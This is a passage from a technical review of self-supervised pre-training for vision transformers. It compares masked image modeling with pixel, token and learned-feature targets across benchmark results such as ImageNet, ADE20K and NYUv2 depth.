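| Fine-tuning, iNaturalist 2021 | 66.0% | 69.4% |

The term helps most when the encoder is frozen and makes no real difference after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on other datasets showed a clear gain on iNaturalist, but only 0.3 points on a set of bird photographs and 0.5 on a set of cars. The ImageNet models trained for only 200 epochs. MAE's linear score is more than ten points higher after its full 1,600, so the term's benefit might shrink with longer training. The term also raised SimMIM's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 54.3% to 61.1%.

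A high effective rank is useful only if the additional directions carry information about the images. On ImageNet-100, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the linear score from 67.5% to 45.1%, far below that of plain MAE. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training putting too little weight on reconstruction.

The theory also offers an explanation for high masking ratios. The hidden pairing helps classification when it links images of the same class and harms it when it links images of different classes. Masking more of each image creates more useful links by removing the details that distinguish one car from another, but eventually it also removes those that distinguish a car from a lorry. In the 2026 paper's simplified model, each patch comes from a pool, and a share $r$ of the pool is common to two classes. If every visible patch is common to both, the class can only be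 guessed. With $r = 0.9$, guessing gives the wrong label for about 0.3% of views when 49 patches are visible and 17% when only ten are.

Zhang and colleagues estimated both effects on 2,000 real images from ImageNet-100. They masked each image in five ways and replaced the patches with discrete codes, so that different images could share the same codes. The weighted sum of the two effects was lowest at a masking ratio of about 80%, close to MAE's 75%. But the weights come from an upper bound on the error, and the sum varied by only a few per cent between ratios of 50% and 90%.

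### How tokens can vary while images do not

Park and colleagues find varied representations in masked networks, while Zhang and colleagues find a collapse. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of vectors. Park and colleagues' main evidence of diversity comes from comparing the tokens within one image, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure effective rank across the representations of different images.

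Suppose every image has four tokens, and a network represents them as $a\mathbf{e}_1$, $a\mathbf{e}_2$, $a\mathbf{e}_3$ and $a\mathbf{e}_4$. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_1$ to $\mathbf{e}_4$ are orthogonal and the same for every image, while the number $a$ depends on the image. Within an image, the tokens have cosine similarities of 0 and an effective rank of 4, the maximum for four tokens. Their average is always a multiple of $\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3+\mathbf{e}_4$, so the averages have an effective rank of 1 across images. The tokens of all images together occupy only four dimensions, however many images there are.

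A contrastive network can give all four tokens of an image the same vector while giving each image a different one. The effective rank is then 1 within an image and possibly hundreds across images.

Real networks are much less extreme, but measurements of them show the same tendencies. Park and colleagues also found that the average patch features of different images spread out less in SimMIM than in MoCo v3, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. This may be another reason masked methods score low on linear probes, which usually take the average of the patches as input. A segmentation head takes the individual patches as input and also depends on how much they vary within an image.

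### Whether masking causes the diversity

When Zhang and colleagues trained MAE without masking, its linear accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell to 17.4%. But Wei and colleagues found that feature distillation can produce diverse attention heads without masking. In this method, a trained teacher network and a student network with random initial weights receive the same complete image. The student learns to match the teacher's output vector for every patch, after each vector is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

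In the deeper layers of DINO, CLIP and DeiT (a supervised transformer), the heads all attended over nearly the same distance. In the deeper layers of students distilled from these models, the distance varied widely from head to head, and the heads' attention maps were less alike. The students' attention also depended more on the relative positions of patches. MAE already had these properties, and distilling it changed little.

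| Teacher | Fine-tuned accuracy before | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| DeiT | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 83.8% |

DINO's linear score fell from 78.2% to 76.1%, so the student came to resemble a masked network in that respect too. The students' different position encoding doesn't explain the gains. With the original encoding, the DINO student still reached 83.4%, compared with 83.6% with the new one after the same shortened training.

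The choice of target mattered more. In those shorter runs, a student that matched DINO's vectors for all patches scored 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for matching only their average and 82.2% for matching only the class token. This suggests that the benefit comes from giving each patch its own target rather than from masking.

A theoretical result supports that reading. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, study a one-layer, single-head transformer. In their setup, each image belongs to a cluster, which determines how the image is divided into one large "global" area, such as an animal's fur, and several small "local" areas, such as the leaves behind it. All the patches in an area have the same feature at the same strength, and the features of different areas are orthogonal.

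Let $a_i$ be the total attention that a patch gives to the visible patches of area $i$. If the patch is hidden and belongs to area $j$, and every feature has strength 1, the squared error of its reconstruction is

$$(1-a_j)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i^2.$$

The error in predicting a hidden patch is zero only if all the attention goes to the patch's own area. For example, when the model predicts a hidden patch of leaves, any attention to fur makes the prediction worse. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this solution for patches in both global and local areas. When the global area is large enough, training first reduces the attention that patches in local areas give to it, then increases the attention they give to their own area.

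The contrastive network in the same model averages its output over all patches before comparing two views. The similarity of the views is a sum with one term for each area, the product of the attention the two views give to that area. It is high if both views attend to the same area, whichever patches the attention comes from. Attention starts out uniform, so if 100 patches are fur and 10 are leaves, the fur contributes about 100 times as much to the similarity as the leaves. The fur therefore has the larger gradient, and by the end of training every patch attends to fur, including the patches of leaves.

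The two networks in this model differ because of their losses, not masking, since both train on randomly masked images. One loss depends on predicting each patch correctly, and the other only on summarising the image well. The model has only one head, so it can't be used to explain why heads differ. It also makes reconstruction unusually easy, because the network can restore a hidden patch by copying a visible one from the same area. Varied attention of this kind may reflect copying from neighbours more than a rich set of features.

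In *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, Kong and Zhang (2022) argue that masking is the most important part of masked image modeling. They rewrite MAE's loss as a comparison between representations of the visible and hidden patches. On this view, MAE learns features that stay the same when something covers part of the image. To test this, they compared how MAE, MoCo v3 and a supervised network represent complete and masked images. Only MAE's representations remained very similar when most patches were missing.

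Kong and Zhang then kept the masking and replaced pixel reconstruction with a contrastive loss. After 100 passes of pre-training, the contrastive version scored 82.9% with fine-tuning, against 83.1% for MAE. Its linear score was much lower, at 41.1% against 54.5%, but they traced this to the mask tokens in its encoder. Removing those tokens raised the score to 56.2%.

Pixel prediction appears not to be essential, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the new loss still compared the views patch by patch. When Kong and Zhang applied the loss to the class token instead, fine-tuned accuracy dropped to 82.5%, and with the average of the patches it dropped to 82.6%. These differences are small, but they agree with the distillation results. They didn't report how varied the attention was in any of these versions, which would have been a more direct test.

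In another experiment they pre-trained on very few images, in one case just one, and then fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. The network still did clearly better than one that started from random weights, although it can't have learned much about objects from one picture. Part of the benefit of masked pre-training therefore seems to be good starting weights. Wei and colleagues came to a similar view after adding random noise to the weights of their fine-tuned networks. For most of the teachers they tried, the noise changed the distilled student's loss less than the teacher's. Networks with diverse heads may therefore score better after fine-tuning because they are easier to train further, not because they detect more features.

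## Pixels, discrete tokens or learned features as the target

A network can learn from a partly masked photograph by predicting the missing pixels or any description of them that a program can compute from the original. The network doesn't have to predict details that the description leaves out. Since 2021, many researchers have kept the masking but used different descriptions as the target.

### Targets that stay fixed

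Raw pixels keep every detail of the image, and MAE's normalised pixels remove only each patch's brightness and contrast. The network is therefore penalised for every detail it gets wrong, including those it could not have predicted from the visible patches. *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a network filled in a plausible balloon but confused red with black, which produced a large error.

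*BEiT* takes its discrete codes from a tokenizer, a separate network trained beforehand on 250 million images.

1. The tokenizer turns the image into a 14 × 14 grid of codes, one per patch. It was trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the codes, so it tends to drop whatever the decoder can do without.
2. BEiT hides patches in blocks of at least 16 and puts mask tokens in their place.
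3. The encoder processes the whole sequence, and an output layer gives each possible code a probability at every hidden position. The loss is the same as BERT's, with codes in place of words.

The paper compared codes with pixels after 300 passes through ImageNet. The last column is mIoU on ADE20K.

| Target | Hidden area | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Blocks | 82.9% | 44.7 |
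| Codes | Random patches | 82.8% | 42.9 |
| Pixels | Blocks | 81.0% | 41.4 |
| Pixels | Random patches | 80.5% | 37.1 |

The pixel versions scored below the 81.8% that the same architecture reaches without pre-training. But MAE reaches 83.6% by predicting pixels, so this set-up was probably a poor fit for pixel targets.

Wei and colleagues' method, MaskFeat, predicts a hand-designed description of the image, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). A program subtracts neighbouring pixels to find the strength and direction of the brightness change at each point. It divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels, adds up the strengths in each cell for nine ranges of direction, and scales the nine totals to a vector of length 1. With four cells per patch and three colour channels, the target has 108 numbers instead of 768 pixel values. It records which way the edges run but not exactly where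 they are within a cell, and the scaling removes local contrast.

Wei and colleagues trained ViT-B on different targets with one recipe:

| Target | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | 81.8% |
| Pixels | 82.5% |
| BEiT's codes | 82.8% |
| HOG | 83.6% |
| Features of a trained DINO network | 84.0% |
| Features of a supervised ViT-B | 81.9% |
| A class label for each patch | 78.8% |

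Without the scaling step, HOG scored 82.2%, slightly less than pixels. Much of HOG's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring contrast, which MAE's normalised pixels also do. The codes scored only 0.3 points more than pixels, so a vocabulary isn't essential for images. DINO's features scored highest, but using them requires training DINO first, which takes about 1,500 passes through ImageNet. With 1,600 passes of masked training, their lead over HOG shrank to 0.2 points.

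Features learned from labels were poor targets. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because a class label stays the same whatever the local shape and texture, so predicting it teaches a network little about an object's internal structure.

### Targets from the network's own teacher

A network can also supply its own learned targets, with no separately trained model. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, do this with a slowly updated teacher like DINO's:

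1. The teacher processes the complete image.
2. At each position hidden from the student, the method normalises the outputs of the teacher's top six layers and averages them. This average is the target.
3. The student processes the image with 60% of its patches replaced by mask tokens and predicts the targets.
4. After each training step, the teacher's weights $\Delta$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$: $\Delta \leftarrow \tau\Delta + (1-\tau)\theta$.

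With $\tau = 0.9998$, the value used for images, the influence of old weights halves about every 3,500 steps, or five to six passes through ImageNet.

Attention mixes information from the whole input into each target. In text, "bank" can have one target in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money, whereas BERT's target is the same word in both. When Baevski and colleagues let the teacher attend only to a small area around each position, results got worse for both speech and images. On text the method helped little overall, averaging 82.7 on GLUE compared with 82.5 for a BERT-style model trained in the same way.

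I-JEPA (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023) takes its targets only from the teacher's last layer and, like MAE, keeps hidden patches out of the encoder. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A narrow transformer, the predictor, receives the vectors of the visible patches and a mask token for each target position. It predicts a vector for each target, and training reduces the distance between this vector and the teacher's. The targets usually lie in four large blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image.

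*iBOT* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) turns the teacher's output for each patch into probabilities over 8,192 learned categories, which the student learns to match at the hidden positions. This resembles BEiT's task, except that a patch can be, for example, 70% one category and 30% another. iBOT also keeps DINO's loss on the class token, which compares two altered views of the image.

### Why learned targets can collapse

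Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the target and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{vis}}$ the visible patches. As in denoising, the squared error has a floor, however good the encoder $f$ and predictor $g$ are:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{vis}})) - \mathbf{t} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{x}_{\text{vis}}].$$

The data determine this floor when the targets are pixels, but when the targets are learned, training can lower it by making $\mathbf{t}$ easier to predict. The floor falls to zero if the targets collapse, meaning that $\mathbf{t}$ becomes the same for every input.

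Blocking the gradient to the teacher and updating it slowly usually prevents collapse. Baevski and colleagues saw collapse most often when the learning rate was too high, when the teacher changed too fast, or when neighbouring targets were very similar, as in speech. For speech, they normalise each feature over the whole recording, so that no feature can have the same value throughout.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much iBOT depends on its class-token loss, using the smaller ViT-S:

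| Target for hidden patches | Class-token loss | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own teacher | Yes | 69.1% | 74.2% | 81.5% |
| Own teacher | No | 9.5% | 29.8% | 79.4% |
| Frozen DINO network | No | 44.3% | 60.0% | 81.7% |
| BEiT's codes | No | 6.9% | 23.5% | 81.4% |
| None (DINO) | Yes | 67.9% | 72.5% | 80.6% |

Without the class-token loss, the network's own targets were nearly useless, and fine-tuned accuracy was no better than the 79.9% of a ViT-S without pre-training. Using a frozen DINO teacher solved much of the problem, which suggests that the fault was in the quality of the targets rather than the prediction task. The class-token loss isn't the only remedy, since data2vec and I-JEPA work without it.

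### How the mask and the target interact

I-JEPA is far more sensitive to the shape of the mask than MAE. With a small share of ImageNet's labels, it scored 54.2% using its usual blocks but 17.6% using random patches covering the same area. To investigate why, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained ViT-S on ImageNet-100 with eight families of masks that differed only in how the targets were arranged. Each mask left 76 patches visible and had 92 to predict.

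The score $\nu$ measures how much coarse structure a mask hides. It is the share of square windows of 32, 64 or 128 pixels touching the target area that contain no visible patch, weighted by how much detail natural images have at each scale. A strip one patch tall can cover as much area as a block, but nearly every window that touches it also includes visible patches, so its $\nu$ is close to zero. Simple smoothing algorithms also restored strips much better than blocks.

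The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100:

| Hidden area | $\nu$ | Pixel target | Learned target (I-JEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 0.02 | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 0.02 | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Twelve small blocks | 0.10 | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Quadrants | 0.31 | 55.5% | 57.0% |
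| One block | 0.35 | 58.3% | 62.9% |

The best and worst masks differ by 6.8 points with pixel targets and by 25.1 points with learned targets. The two curves cross between $\nu = 0.10$ and $\nu = 0.18$. Pixels lead by 10 to 14 points below the crossing, and learned targets lead by 1.5 to 6.2 points above it. A comparison that uses only one mask can therefore favour either target, depending on the mask.

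Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to a feedback loop. If the mask lets the student predict the targets by blending nearby patches, training does little to make the encoder represent objects. The teacher then copies this encoder, so its targets become even easier to predict this way, whereas pixel targets stay fixed.

They tested the explanation by freezing the teacher from a finished four-block run and training new students to predict its features. The students scored 67.3% with random masks and 68.8% with four blocks, a gap of 1.5 points. With a moving teacher on the same hardware, the scores were 42.1% and 61.2%, a gap of 19 points. This is good evidence that the mask affects the results mainly by changing the targets, although a block mask had already helped to make the frozen teacher good. BEiT's classification results agree, since its codes are fixed and its ImageNet accuracy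 hardly depended on how the mask was arranged.

Xie and Alanwar also drew 16 placements of four blocks for each image and kept the one with either the highest or the lowest $\nu$. Keeping the highest scored an average of 6.5 points more than keeping the lowest, over five pairs of runs. But hiding more isn't always better. The quadrants did worse than smaller blocks, apparently because many of their patches were too far from anything visible.

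A difference in masking ratio probably explains why the pixel column seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, who found random masks better than blocks for MAE. MAE's encoder sees only 25% of the image, while the encoder here received 39%. With MAE's usual 75% random masking, the pixel network scored 58.5%, close to its best result with blocks. Large blocks probably make the task too hard at such a high ratio.

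Most of these scores average only two runs of a small network, and the theory failed when Xie and Alanwar applied it to sound.

### Predicting several layers, or several views

I-JEPA predicts only the teacher's last layer, which is the furthest from the pixels. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* proposes Bootleg, which predicts the outputs of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 of a 12-block teacher. Bootleg normalises the four vectors and joins them end to end, so each hidden patch of a ViT-B has a target of 3,072 numbers. The paper compared targets using ViT-S, 300 passes through ImageNet and frozen encoders:

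| Target | Linear probe | Attentive probe | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52.9% | 66.7% | 17.7 |
| Block 12 | 56.7% | 68.6% | 18.8 |
| Pixels and block 12 | 59.0% | 70.0% | 21.7 |
| Average of blocks 3 to 12 | 44.1% | 59.9% | 12.8 |
| Average of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 57.2% | 69.8% | 19.8 |
| Blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, joined | 67.8% | 74.4% | 26.6 |

Joining the layers worked much better than averaging them, as data2vec does. Averaging can lose information. If a number is +1 in one layer and −1 in another, the average is 0, the same as if both were 0.

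Predicting the early layers also seems to stabilise training. When the network predicted only block 12, its nearest-neighbour accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes and its effective rank collapsed. When it predicted four blocks, accuracy kept rising over 1,200 passes. Block 1 is only one layer away from the pixels, so its output stays closely tied to the image. But Bootleg still collapses without its slow teacher, and it depends on how the image is masked, since random masks cut its linear score from 67.8% to 32.3%.

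With a fully trained, frozen ViT-B encoder, Bootleg scored 30.9 on ADE20K, compared with 24.7 for MAE, 19.3 for I-JEPA and 32.6 for iBOT. The I-JEPA model was the paper's own reproduction, whose linear accuracy on ImageNet was about six points below the published figure, so Bootleg's real advantage over I-JEPA may be smaller.

Yamada and Tsai (2026), in *PhiJEPA*, also give the network two targets, but both come from the teacher's last layer. They make two copies of an image and independently alter the colours, blur or noise of each. The student receives a quarter of the patches from one copy and predicts the teacher's vectors for hidden patches of the other. A small network then converts each prediction into the teacher's vector for the same patch of the unaltered image.

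| Student's input | Predicted view | Pascal VOC mIoU | Attentive probe, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 66.2 | 73.7% |
| Altered | Unaltered | 65.4 | 74.3% |
| Altered | Differently altered | 65.9 | 73.8% |
| Altered | Differently altered, then unaltered | 69.2 | 75.8% |

Altering the input helped segmentation only in combination with the second prediction. The full method takes about 55% more computation than the version in the first row and did worse at recognising objects behind a large obstruction (47.1% against 50.9%). Each row comes from a single pre-training run. Yamada and Tsai expect the method to help less where fine colour or texture matters, because it treats changes in them as irrelevant.

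### Image-level losses in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built *DINOv2* on iBOT's two losses, an image-level loss on the class token and a patch-level loss at the hidden positions. DINOv2 uses a separate output network for each loss, whereas iBOT uses one for both. It also adds a term that spreads apart the features of the images in a batch, and ends training with a short stage at higher resolution.

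The two losses can conflict in long training. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 7 billion parameters on 1.7 billion images. Classification kept improving, but segmentation began to decline after roughly 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch vectors became more like the class token, and maps of the similarity between patches became noisier. The image-level loss apparently came to dominate. It rewards a good summary of the image but does not keep a patch of sky distinct from the bird in front of it. The patch-level loss couldn't fully prevent the decline, since its targets come from a teacher that follows the student.

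Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint whose patch features were still good. Let $\mathbf{X}_S$ hold the student's patch vectors for an image, one per row and each scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbf{X}_G$ hold those of the earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ is the cosine similarity of two patches, so the loss preserves which patches resemble each other without fixing their vectors. Rotating all the vectors together, for example, doesn't change the loss. The features can therefore keep improving for classification while sky and bird stay distinct. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation recovered within about 10,000 more steps. As with Xie and Alanwar's frozen teacher, using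 a target that no longer changed with the student prevented a decline that had occurred with a moving target.

### The case for pixels and the case for learned targets

Supporters of pixel targets argue that what a network learns should depend on the data more than on human choices. Pixels hold information at every level, from the texture of a wall to the layout of a room, and predicting them requires no teacher and no guard against collapse. People still choose settings such as the masking ratio and the normalisation, but they make fewer choices. The Bootleg paper's tests on counting, geometry and spatial reasoning offer some support for pixels. With ViT-L, MAE averaged 45.4% on these tasks, Bootleg 41.5% and I-JEPA 38.0%. However, data2vec 2.0, a later version of data2vec, scored 46.5%, so learned targets don't always lose this information. At larger scale, Pixio, a 2025 successor to MAE,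 is competitive with DINOv3 on some dense tasks.

The argument for learned targets is that much of what pixels contain is unpredictable, and an encoder that ignores it gives features that are easier to read out. But a learned target removes only uncertainty about details that the teacher ignores. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give the example of a street scene whose hidden part could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. I-JEPA makes one prediction, which tends towards an average of the possible vectors, much as MAE's prediction tends towards a blur. Giakoumoglou and colleagues let the predictor draw from several possibilities, and Huang and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by giving the predictor a caption.

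Whether predicting learned features instead of pixels makes a representation easier for a probe to read also depends on the method. I-JEPA's published linear-probe score with ViT-B is 72.9%, against 68.0% for MAE. In the Bootleg paper's reproduction, the two were level on the linear probe, and MAE led on the attentive probe by 76.0% to 72.4%. The larger gains came from methods that also predict earlier layers or add an image-level loss, so replacing pixels with a teacher's last layer is probably not enough by itself to produce them.

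## Image tasks that need fine detail

Researchers call three kinds of image task fine-grained. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel. Fine-grained classification assigns one label per image but must distinguish similar categories, such as two species of bird. Geometric tasks estimate depth (how far each point is from the camera), pose (how the camera or a person's joints are positioned), or correspondence (which point in one image matches a given point in another).

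A representation can work for segmentation, depth estimation or species identification and fail at the other two. Suppose a photograph shows a willow warbler on a twig and a chiffchaff on a branch a metre behind it. The birds look almost the same, but the willow warbler usually has paler legs. If each patch vector records only the kind of thing in the patch (bird, wood, leaf or sky), a linear head can outline both birds, but it can't identify the chiffchaff or work out which bird is nearer, because their vectors are identical. If the vectors record only distance from the camera, a head can place the willow warbler in front, but it can't separate the bird's feet from the twig they grip. If a single vector for the whole picture records the leg colours, a head could use it to identify both species but not to locate either bird.

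### Masked and supervised pre-training compared

In 2023, Xie, Geng and colleagues, in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, compared SimMIM with supervised pre-training on geometric tasks and tasks that involve distinguishing similar categories. They first compared attention heads using KL divergence, which is zero when two heads distribute attention identically and grows as they attend to different tokens. SimMIM's heads differed in every layer. In a supervised network and in MoCo v3, the heads grew more alike with depth and were almost the same in the last three layers, much as Park and colleagues found for contrastive training.

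To test whether this uniformity does harm, they removed the last two to eight layers of a supervised network before fine-tuning it. The smaller network estimated human poses better than the full one and depth about as well. Removing layers from SimMIM's network brought no improvement. The last supervised layers were evidently a hindrance, but the reason may be that they specialise in ImageNet's classes, not that their heads are alike. By another measure, SimMIM's network was the less diverse of the two. The similarity between representations in its different layers was 0.9 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in the supervised network.

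The table shows their results after fine-tuning, all with the same Swin transformer. Depth errors are in metres, and lower is better. ImageNet-22K is the larger collection from which the usual ImageNet comes.

| Task | Supervised, ImageNet | Supervised, ImageNet-22K | SimMIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (Birdsnap) | 81.8% | – | 83.7% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist 2018) | 77.7% | – | 79.6% |
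| Average of seven other classification sets | 89.7% | – | 86.1% |
| Human pose (COCO) | 75.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Human pose in crowds (CrowdPose) | 70.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| Indoor depth error (NYUv2) | 0.352 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| Driving depth error (KITTI) | 2.313 | 2.240 | 2.050 |
| Tracking an object in video (LaSOT) | 69.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

SimMIM did better on every geometric task in the table, even against a network trained on many more labelled images, though its lead in tracking was small. In classification, supervised training did better where ImageNet already covers the categories, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worse on bird species. Xie and colleagues also tested five sets of 1,000 classes, increasingly distant from ImageNet's. SimMIM led by 0.2 points on the nearest set and by 0.5 to 0.9 on the others, but its lead did not grow steadily with distance.

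Object detection requires naming an object and drawing a box around it. The network pre-trained with SimMIM, a masked method, scored 52.9, and the network pre-trained with supervision scored 51.9. During detection training, the error in placing boxes fell faster after masked pre-training, while the error in naming objects fell faster after supervised pre-training.

This is good evidence that masked prediction retains spatial information that classification discards. But these comparisons are only with supervised training, so they can't show whether other label-free methods would have done as well.

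### Pixio, a masked autoencoder at large scale

Most researchers who want a ready-made encoder trained without labels now choose one from the DINO family. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, tested whether pixel prediction can compete at a similar scale. Their model, Pixio, keeps MAE's pixel targets and 75% masking ratio but makes four changes:

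- The decoder has 32 layers, up from 8.
- The mask hides squares of 4 × 4 patches instead of single patches.
- The encoder has eight class tokens, up from one.
- The training set contains 2 billion images from the web, where MAE used 1.3 million from ImageNet.

The deeper decoder is meant to free the encoder's last layers from producing pixels. In MAE's original 32-layer ViT-H encoder, a linear head segmented ADE20K better from layer 20 than from the last layer (38.4 against 35.1 mIoU). Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the design changes on ImageNet-21K, using 2 × 2 squares and four class tokens. Each row adds one change to the row above:

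| Design | NYUv2 depth error | ADE20K mIoU | ImageNet, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.431 | 35.8 | 35.3% |
| 32-layer decoder | 0.410 | 40.4 | 55.8% |
| Masks of 2 × 2 patches | 0.358 | 44.5 | 63.3% |
| Four class tokens | 0.360 | 44.8 | 75.1% |

Larger masks helped depth estimation most. The extra class tokens greatly improved whole-image classification but made almost no difference to the dense tasks.

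Depth estimation and segmentation may also benefit from different masks. With 75% of the image hidden, masking squares of 2 × 2 patches gave a lower depth error than 4 × 4 squares for all three decoders tested, while 4 × 4 squares gave better segmentation for two of the three. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network learns fine spatial relationships from small gaps and broader context from large ones. However, small squares lost their advantage in depth estimation when 62.5% of the image was hidden, and mixing the two sizes during training didn't help. Squares of 8 × 8 patches did badly, probably because too much of their content is unpredictable.

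Web images include many product photographs and pages of text. Pixio's training therefore samples images more often if an earlier version of the model reconstructed them poorly, and it leaves out images with little variety of colour. This selection raised the ADE20K score from 44.7 to 46.8. When Yang and colleagues trained MAE's original design on the same images, it scored only 37.2. More data alone therefore did little for segmentation, and most of the improvement came from the new design.

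For the main comparison, they trained an encoder with 5.4 billion parameters and distilled it into smaller ones. The table compares the 631-million-parameter version with other frozen encoders. The DPT head is a trainable network that combines features from four stages of the encoder.

| Test | MAE (631M) | DINOv2 (1.1B) | DINOv3 (841M) | Pixio (631M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 depth error, linear head | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
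| NYUv2 depth error, DPT head | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| KITTI depth error, DPT head | 2.740 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| ADE20K mIoU, linear head | 35.2 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| ADE20K mIoU, DPT head | 37.6 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Satellite images (LoveDA) mIoU, DPT head | 50.2 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 54.7 |

Pixio's error in depth estimation with a linear head is about a third lower than DINOv3's. The two perform about equally well in segmentation.

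Pixio also did well at 3D reconstruction, where a network receives two photographs of a scene and estimates the scene's shape and the cameras' positions. On a set of indoor scenes, it scored 80.5 for camera pose, against 68.5 for DINOv3, 73.2 for a smaller DINOv2 and 65.6 for MAE. On outdoor scenes, it scored 37.8, against 26.9 for DINOv3. However, the older MAE located points slightly more accurately in a set of synthetic scenes. In simulated robot tasks, Pixio averaged 78.4%, against 75.3% for DINOv3 and 77.2% for R3M, an encoder made for robots.

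Pixio lost some of its advantage in depth under the protocol of the depth-estimation model Depth Anything V2, which trains the whole network on five synthetic datasets and then tests its estimates of relative depth on images from other sources. On KITTI, Pixio's relative error was 0.083, compared with 0.081 for DINOv3 and 0.074 for DINOv2. On Sintel, an animated film, it was 0.535, compared with 0.393 for DINOv3. Pixio still had the lowest errors on NYUv2 and on both the indoor and outdoor parts of DIODE. Yang and colleagues attribute the KITTI result to the million or more street images in DINOv2's training data. Pixio also trails DINOv3 on the ImageNet linear probe, but ImageNet photographs make up a tenth of the images DINOv3 processes in training.

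These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting pixels, because the models also differ in data, size and distillation. Size can't explain Pixio's leads over DINOv3, which is larger and was distilled from a larger teacher. Differences in data could explain some of them, but the comparisons don't include a DINO-style model trained on Pixio's images, which would test this. The 631-million-parameter Pixio learned by matching its teacher's vectors, which are learned targets. But the teacher trained on pixels alone and did as well on ADE20K and better on depth, so distillation isn't the source of Pixio's strength.

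### Equal data and equal updates

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) is a smaller study that holds the data constant. It compares four objectives, using ViT-B encoders trained for 80,000 updates each on Kinetics-700, a collection of videos of human actions. The objectives are a DINOv2-style combination of losses, MAE, I-JEPA and diffusion. The last three also have video versions, which add a small network after the encoder to combine information across frames. The tests below all use frozen encoders. The pose scores give the share of camera movements that a model estimated within a set tolerance.

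| Test | DINOv2-style | MAE | I-JEPA | Diffusion | Video MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.2% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| Pascal VOC mIoU | 54.7 | 28.5 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| ADE20K mIoU | 25.0 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| NYUv2 depth error | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| KITTI depth error | 5.91 | 7.05 | 6.47 | 9.54 | 8.41 |
| Actions in video (Kinetics-700) | 59.8% | 53.4% | 55.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
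| Camera rotation | 45.2% | 86.2% | 39.0% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Camera translation | 11.1% | 25.1% | 10.8% | 25.1% | 34.8% |
| Tracking points in video | 66.0 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 71.4 |

DINOv2-style training was the strongest overall and scored highest on every single-image test, including depth, but on camera pose it was far behind every method that predicts pixels. The two geometric tasks therefore require different abilities. Estimating depth from a single picture probably depends on recognising what is in it, since a car that looks small is usually far away, while estimating camera movement requires matching exact positions between frames.

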